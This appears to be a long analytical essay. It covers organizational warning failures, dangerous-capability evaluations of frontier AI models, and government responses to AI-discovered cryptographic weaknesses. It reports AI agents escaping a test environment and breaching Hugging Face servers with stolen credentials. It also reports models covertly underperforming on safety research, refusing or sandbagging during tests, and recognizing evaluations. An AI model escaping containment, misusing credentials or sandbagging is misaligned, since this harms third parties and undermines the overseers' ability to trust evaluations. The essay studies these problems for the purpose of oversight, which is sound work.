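On Vaughan's reading, the managers are less to blame than on the commission's, but they are not blameless. The engineers lacked enough data to convince NASA's managers that the launch was unsafe. A stricter manager would have asked for data showing that it was safe, and nobody had any for such a cold morning. A third explanation is groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve harmony. According to *Astronomy* magazine, this was the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book came out. It fits the conference call poorly, since the engineers disagreed openly before their managers overruled them.

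The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 made Vaughan's explanation more convincing. Foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the investigators reported findings similar to hers about Challenger. But Vaughan took part in that investigation, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

What an organization should do depends on which reading is right. If NASA's managers had hidden what they knew, punishing them and protecting whistleblowers would have been a good remedy. But if Vaughan is right, honest people following the rules could have made the same decision again. At Nokia, by contrast, people often hid things deliberately.

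### OpenAI's board and ChatGPT

Directors depend on a company's top managers for information, as top managers depend on their staff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, testified in depositions for Musk's lawsuit that they learned of the release from screenshots on social media, GeekWire reports. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, but she considered OpenAI's procedures for such decisions inadequate.

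Altman called the release a "research preview" built on technology OpenAI already had. He said the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about this launch.

These accounts are compatible, but they differ on whether the release was important enough to report. Altman has a fair case given what people expected in November 2022, because even OpenAI seems to have been surprised by ChatGPT's success. But if management alone decides what is important enough to mention, directors cannot correct its mistakes. The kind of fear found at Nokia played no part here, and the testimony does not show that Altman set out to hide anything.

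Both sides also had reasons to remember events as they did. A year after the release, Toner and McCauley were among the four directors who fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He returned within days. The testimony concerns a product launch, and neither director said that OpenAI had withheld test results about a dangerous ability.

### The dismissals of October 2026

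In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this third-hand account is right, the warning reached the executives, who gave the schedule more weight.

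On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

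OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in dealings with outside evaluators.

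The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

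OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for firing the researchers, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Constantin mentions a report that OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety group that had also examined the incident. This would explain the company's suspicion, but it does not establish what the researchers shared. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

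The firings could have discouraged others from speaking even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three, because employees respond to what they think happened. If they can't tell which conversations broke the rules, they may avoid all similar conversations. It is also possible that the dismissals were unfair but silenced nobody.

So far, the evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from the people OpenAI fired, who had an interest in the dispute. Employees disagreed openly earlier in the year, when 394 of them signed a petition that called for slowing the most advanced AI development. The three researchers described the culture as open until their dismissal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. But his complaint was about publication, and people who can't publish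 a concern may still be able to raise it with their managers.

Better evidence would include a count of the safety concerns staff raised before and after October 2026, along with an anonymous survey run by someone outside OpenAI. A drop in the count could mean either that staff were frightened or that OpenAI had fixed the problems, so the count alone would be hard to interpret.

### Reporting a dangerous capability

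None of these cases involved staff at an AI company finding a dangerous ability in a model and hiding it from their superiors, so the cases cannot show how often that happens. They came to light through a commercial collapse, a fatal accident, a lawsuit and a public dispute, whereas silence that leads to no visible harm usually goes unnoticed.

Some of the conditions at Nokia are weaker at AI companies. Leaders such as Hassabis understand the technology, so their staff would find it harder to mislead them with a good demonstration. Experienced AI researchers can also find other work more easily than a Nokia manager could in Finland, which by Vuori and Huy's reasoning should make them less afraid.

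Slow feedback is a bigger problem with dangerous capabilities than it was with phones. Vuori and Huy suggest that people report more honestly where a mistake has immediate consequences, as on a flight deck. Nokia's managers could hide a delay for months, but everyone found out once the phone was late. If staff understate a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, there may be no sign of it until somebody carries one out.

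This also gives small departures from a rule time to become normal. For example, a lab might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes 20 of 100 hazardous tasks. One model completes 22, but reviewers find that it had seen three of the tasks in training, and they correct the score to 19. The next model completes 24. Most of its new successes are on the easiest tasks, and the previous model has caused no trouble, so the reviewers approve it without the extra safeguards. When the model after that completes 27, the staff can truthfully tell the board that its score is in line with those of earlier models.

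## How capability tests miss dangerous abilities

The reviewers in that example had accurate scores and explained them away, but a score can also be too low to begin with. Evaluators have the job of looking for dangerous abilities, whether they work at an AI company, a government institute or an independent group such as METR. They don't have the busy manager's problem of finding time for the evidence. They can still be late, because a test has five steps and something can go wrong at each of them:

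1. The evaluator chooses a threat, which means deciding who might use the model to do what. If the real danger comes from other people or another method, even a perfect test of this threat will miss it.
2. The evaluator builds tasks. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the tasks are safe substitutes, and a substitute may be easier or harder than the real thing.
3. The evaluator tries to get the model's best performance. This work, known as elicitation, can involve better prompts, software tools, more time or further training. An attacker who does it better will get more out of the model than the test did.
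4. The evaluator compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. If the threshold is vague, nobody can be sure whether a model has crossed it.
5. The company decides what to do. By then it may already be using the model, or a better one.

Biology is the best-documented case, because the public record includes a large experiment with people as well as a series of company verdicts.

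### What 153 novices could do

Many biology tests are written exams. Models were beating experts on some of them by 2025, but an exam can't show whether a beginner with a model could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They focused on the threat of a novice who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

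From June to August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants got no instruction apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

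To succeed, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

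The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Its designers expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

Hong and colleagues found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which is the more useful result for thinking about later models. Small gains at each step can barely change the final result at first and then add up to a sudden jump, as they can when a model works through a long task. If novices get through each of six steps 60% of the time, about 4.7% finish. At 65% per step, 7.5% finish, which in a group of 77 means six people instead of four. At 80%, 26% finish.

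Whether later models can do that depends on what held the participants back. Part of the problem was that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology software makes far fewer such errors. But participants also struggled to handle cells and judge by eye whether they were healthy. A model that writes better text may not help as much with that kind of work, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The team warned against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case.

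The trial's result is also limited by the choice to test novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). A trained scientist would probably have completed many of the steps where the novices failed, and might need a model's help with something the trial never measured.

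### Getting a model's best performance

Better tools can raise a test score much more than a better model does. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports results from a test of 100 tasks based on real PDF documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them, about 5 points more than the best earlier model, which passed 24.9%. With Anthropic's own harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools, Fable 5 passed 72.7%. With the programming language Python, it passed 87.6%, about 58 points above its original score.

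How long a model is allowed to work also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with far higher limits than usual on the number of tokens, or pieces of text, a model could use. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, typically stop a model after 64,000 tokens, but they allowed 5 million. They also let models keep submitting answers, and in one version told the model whether each answer was right.

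Scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, expert questions and command-line work rose substantially with larger budgets, while other benchmarks gained less. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year, which seems like good scientific practice, may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

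Telling a model whether it has succeeded can make a test more realistic, because attackers often know. Someone breaking into a computer can see whether they got in. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while an attacker who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. In biology, each attempt can take weeks of laboratory work, so extra attempts should help much less.

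Evaluators also have to decide whose effort to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The reviewers liked the principle but wanted details, such as how much computing power the company would use for further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it is to tell whether a biology test has missed an ability. (Mythos is the same model as Fable, with looser safeguards for vetted users.) In one test, the model analyzed a set of RNA sequences, predicted how well others would perform and designed new ones, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, estimates that the human specialists who took the same test had two to ten times the resources,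 and suggests that the model could have done better. Anthropic's own results offer some support for this. The model improved on every measure when it got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. All three changed at once, though, so the extra time may not have been what helped.

Safety training can also hide a model's abilities. Evaluators get around this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused or performed below its ability. Anthropic also suspected that this version had poorer scientific judgment than the released model. Because poor judgment was a main reason for deciding that Mythos 5.1 was not too dangerous, Anthropic said it was modestly less confident in that decision.

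Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked such recognition to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts from a behavior audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit examined conduct rather than ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the recognition changed the model's behavior. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

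### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score too close to the top for their scores to distinguish them. This can happen within months. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that uses interactive environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. ARC Prize verified both results. Someone who ran the test once a year could have seen scores go from near zero to perfect between one run and the next.

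The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Evaluators can't rely on forecasts to know when to have a replacement ready, given that a well-informed crowd guessed 20 points too low on the hacking test Cybench.

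Dangerous-capability tests wear out in the same way. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It did run five automated biology tests, each with a mark that it considers notable:

| Test | Notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
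| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | All criteria met for all 10 viruses, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 human specialists | Reached |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialized protein model | Reached |

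The image questions can no longer rank Anthropic's recent models. On the current version of the questions, Mythos 5 scores 0.59 and Opus 5 scores 0.55, but on the previous version Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56.

Anthropic judges these results against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The virology and DNA tests concern this threshold, and Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

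Mythos 5.1 passed both tests aimed at CB-2, which covered RNA and virus shells. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached CB-2, because it regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient for such work. That is reasonable, but it means the tests could reassure people only while models were failing them. Once a model passes, the decision depends on human experts' judgment.

Three experts rated Mythos 5.1 on chemical weapons, using a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in total. It also objects that nobody outside the company appears to have checked the biology verdict before release, although outsiders had examined other risks.

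The threshold, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" with new weapons, now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which sounds much like the old wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes the new definition for leaving out other ways a model could contribute.

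There is a good argument for the new wording, since "significantly help" could describe a search engine, whereas a shortage of experts is a real obstacle to making such weapons. But when a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders struggle to tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5 stricter biology safeguards than earlier models, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies make many of their real decisions in this gray area.

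### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its next model on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It again decided that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card.

Teams using the model had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the reports written with Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. In the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analyzing data, but it overrated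 the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but he wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects that someday a model will make a sudden leap, or someone will find a way around the weaknesses of existing models. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

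He offers no example of a leap that Anthropic missed, and the method might well catch one in a finished model before its release. He is more convincing when he doubts that the method can warn of a leap beforehand. Each verdict rests on a list of weaknesses, and the scores don't show how close those weaknesses are to disappearing. If a weapon takes many steps and poor judgment spoils most attempts, better judgment could raise feasibility quickly, as in the six-step example. In its discussion of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale."

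A leap in capability might not require a new model. The teams had serious operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. Fixing those problems could make the same model more useful to an attacker months after Anthropic had judged it safe enough.

### Results that arrive after newer models

Good experiments with people are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. In those six months, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. By late 2026, releases were even closer together. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 on September 22, three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1. An eight-week trial of Opus 5.5 that started that day would still have been running when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

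Academic studies have an even longer delay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. They used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the models in 12,668 of these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about four points a year.

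Most papers don't report when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. A health official who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a cheap, two-year-old model with its most useful features turned off.

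The companies' own tests are much faster, but they mostly happen around a release, and companies use some models only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web.

### When tests exaggerate the danger

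Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The novice trial suggests that exam results carry over poorly to the laboratory, so Mythos 5.1's score of more than twice the experts' average on virology questions may not mean that it can turn beginners into virologists. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with models and 12% of those without would complete the workflow. Both predictions were too high, and the trial did not find the advantage that the forecasters expected.

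People's impressions of how much a model helps are also unreliable. Over the eight weeks, novices without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it was helping. The 27 participants who said they could not have managed without Mythos 5.2 may also be wrong, since there was no comparison group to show what people achieve in 16 hours without it.

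A poorly designed test can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Anthropic plans to stop using the DNA-screening test because its automatic grader may pass designs that would never produce a working virus and reject approaches that might.

Caution has drawbacks when the danger is smaller than it looks. Fable 5's biology safeguards switched users to a weaker model when their questions seemed risky, and this often happened to patients and doctors asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced changes that cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Even so, too much caution is the safer mistake, because a company can loosen a safeguard within weeks but nobody can withdraw a weapon that a model has already helped someone build.

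### Evaluators and incumbent firms

Evaluators who keep a test because it suited earlier models make a mistake similar to that of Kasper's engineers, who judged Canon's machine by the features that mattered in their own. A company that compares each model only with the previous one can let its standards drift, as NASA did. A company that tests its own model also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a launch if the result is bad, much as Polaroid would have lost film sales if its digital cameras had succeeded. This conflict makes the lack of an outside check on Anthropic's biology verdict more serious, although the reviewers who complained about it reached the same conclusion as the company.

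Capability tests have other problems with no real equivalent at those firms. A model may refuse, hold back or recognize a test, whereas a competitor's examination did not make Canon's machine perform worse. An evaluator's mistake can stay hidden for longer than Nokia's delays did.

An evaluator who calls a model safe has to be right about every harmful use that a capable person might find, including uses that depend on tools nobody had built at the time of the test. This is harder to establish than a new technology's commercial value, because a company can profit from a single good use.

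## Why governments act late on warnings they have received

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a model sometimes has to warn a government. Governments have often done little about serious warnings. Researchers call the delay or failure to act on a credible warning the warning-response gap. Much of what they know about it comes from surprise attacks, because archives eventually open and show who knew what.

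### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers were already reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the attack was still a surprise. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that points to other dangers or to none.

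In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. This now looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports. On November 27 the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders what it called a war warning and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets. The army's commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easy targets for bombers. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw a large group of planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. An officer told them not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers from California.

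In each case somebody had a sensible reason to think the signal was harmless. Wohlstetter concluded that people had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit what they already expected. She also warned about hindsight, because a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed with Wohlstetter in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991). He argued that there was hardly any signal to find, because no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had not told its diplomats about the plan, and its fleet kept radio silence. Kahn is more convincing on whether anyone could have named the target, but Wohlstetter still explains why commanders who had been told that war was close weren't ready for an air raid.

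### Leaders who already have the warning

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who used the intelligence made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analyzed it. Leaders are busy and believe in their policies, and both affect how they interpret new evidence. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion of 1941 and dismissed them, partly because he suspected that Britain was trying to drag him into the war.

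Betts was also pessimistic about remedies. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate, but colleagues soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. It can warn more readily, but then more of its warnings will be wrong. In the spring of 1973, Israel took expensive precautions against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. That October, it began calling up most of its reserves only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

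Ariel Levite argued in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that scholars had been treating weak material as warning and then blaming leaders for ignoring it. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, which the US Navy won with the help of much better intelligence about Japan's plans. The comparison is a little unfair, because the United States was already at war by then and nobody had to be persuaded that Japan might attack. The 1973 case also supports Betts less than it once did. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Uri Bar-Joseph argues that the head of Israel's military intelligence let his superiors believe that special listening devices were switched on when they were not. If he is right, Israel's leaders were relying on the lack of warning from devices that were switched off.

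Later researchers looked beyond surprise attacks. Alexander George and Jane Holl, in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), pointed out that leaders may resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a decision they want to avoid. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, reported an informant's claim that militias were preparing to kill Tutsi, and said he planned to seize the militias' weapons. UN headquarters told him not to. Three months earlier, a raid in Somalia had killed 18 American soldiers, and few governments wanted another dangerous mission.

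Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto criticized this literature in *Warning about War* (2020). They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which may fail because the source lacks credibility or the message is vague. They also think hindsight has led people to exaggerate how many clear warnings leaders ignored. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares intelligence failures with attacks that governments prevented. He found that broad warnings rarely led to action, while precise ones often did if leaders were receptive. Precise warnings tend to come late, so a government that waits for one can only use measures that work quickly.

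### The arithmetic of false alarms

Leaders are often right to doubt a warning. Suppose an agency examines 10,000 situations, of which 100, or 1%, are real threats. It detects 90% of the real threats, so it issues 90 correct warnings. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 9,900 harmless situations, which adds 495 false warnings. Only about 15% of its 585 warnings are correct.

The agency can change these rates, with very different results:

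| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 15.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 595 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 189 | 47.6% |
| 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 4.8% |

Perfect detection barely makes a warning more believable, because most warnings still come from harmless situations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% roughly triples the share of warnings that are correct. The last row shows Betts's problem, in which an agency misses almost nothing but 95% of its warnings are wrong.

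A second source also helps. If another agency with the same rates checks the 585 warnings independently, it will repeat 81 of the correct ones and about 25 of the false ones. A warning from both agencies is right about 77% of the time. But two agencies often rely on the same informant or the same assumption, and then the second warning adds much less.

A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. If the threat is real with probability *p*, and acting would avoid a loss of *L*, acting is worth *pL* on average. It makes sense when *pL* is greater than the cost *C*, or

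*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If acting costs 10 and would avoid a loss (*L*) of 100, the government should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. At 15.4%, it should respond to all 585 warnings, spending 5,850 to avoid losses of 9,000. But *L* includes only the loss that acting would avoid. If the response works half the time, *L* falls to 50, the cutoff rises to 20%, and the government should ignore the same warnings.

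### Why officials may not follow the rule

If a government followed the rule, 495 of its 585 responses would be to disasters that were not coming. Its officials would have to explain each of those 495 responses, and they would not personally receive the savings from any disaster they prevented.

Suppose an official gets one unit of blame for a false alarm and *B* units for ignoring a real threat. If a warning has a 15.4% chance of being real, the official is better off acting only if *B* is above 5.5. A successful response may leave nothing for the public to see, and if people count it as a false alarm too, the threshold rises to 6.5. If investigators would also trace a failure to this official only one time in three, it rises to 19.5. The official would then do better by waiting even if the public blamed officials ten times as much for a disaster as for a false alarm, matching the stakes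 in the example.

Officials have lost their jobs over false alarms. In 1976, US health officials feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis, and David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, was dismissed the next year. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation avoided about $15 of later damage. The study covers floods and storms, but politicians who respond to voters would have the same reason to wait when they receive intelligence warnings.

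### From HAWK to the December warnings

In 2026, AI companies warned governments about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of today's internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. A powerful enough quantum computer could quickly recover the primes from the result. Governments have therefore been preparing post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems.

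The first public sign of trouble came on July 28, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for post-quantum digital signatures. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for instance, cuts an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it on July 29, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no users were at risk, but anyone responsible for encryption now had evidence that AI could find flaws that specialists had missed.

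Four months later, several warnings arrived in one week:

| Date | Who | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | AI models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards |
| December 2 | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Operators of the most sensitive government networks should "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography |
| December 2 | NSA, with two other US agencies | Discoveries by AI companies affected cryptography in use, but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" |
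| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid, but there was no immediate threat |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet |

The November 30 result was noise, in Wohlstetter's sense, for anyone trying to protect current systems, since it concerned the new standards and outside cryptographers didn't consider it practical. The private discoveries concerned older cryptography already in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to the November 30 research. Britain's agency said the next day that the two were separate (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But it had also just told organizations to keep to their existing schedules, advice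 reported on December 2 in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). A manager who read only that article could easily have decided the whole story was a false alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also reports rumors that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous problem with consequences for encryption.

Officials who had seen the details were in a much better position than the officials Wohlstetter described, because mathematicians can check an attack on a code and nobody could check what Japan intended. If checking cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, then by the same calculation, a warning would be right about 90% of the time. Such a warning from the NSA is also "quite rare", according to Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography and spoke to Paoletto for *Tech Giants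 Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Officials couldn't check whether anyone else had found the same weaknesses, or soon would. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, told journalists he did not expect criminals to be able to use them. The joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also described no immediate threat to the public. Yet the companies said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They presumably know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, so their schedule may be a better guide to the risk than their reassurance. But AI companies also face more determined attackers than most organizations do, and have the resources to move faster.

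The response had to be public enough to make people act without helping attackers or starting a panic. It did not fully succeed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and by Saturday a US official was telling Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), who writes about cybersecurity and national security, argues that official secrecy made this worse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, named no affected algorithms. People relied on hints from company executives and bloggers, including an unconfirmed claim that the discovery affects elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used type of encryption. Soghoian also worries that frightened organizations will rush to replace their encryption. A hurried replacement costs more than a planned one and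 can take important systems down. In the rule above, rushing raises *C*, perhaps by enough to make a slower switch the better choice where the risk is low.

Secrecy also has a purpose, because naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But outsiders had already begun to infer which algorithm it was from the NSA's advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the advice told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

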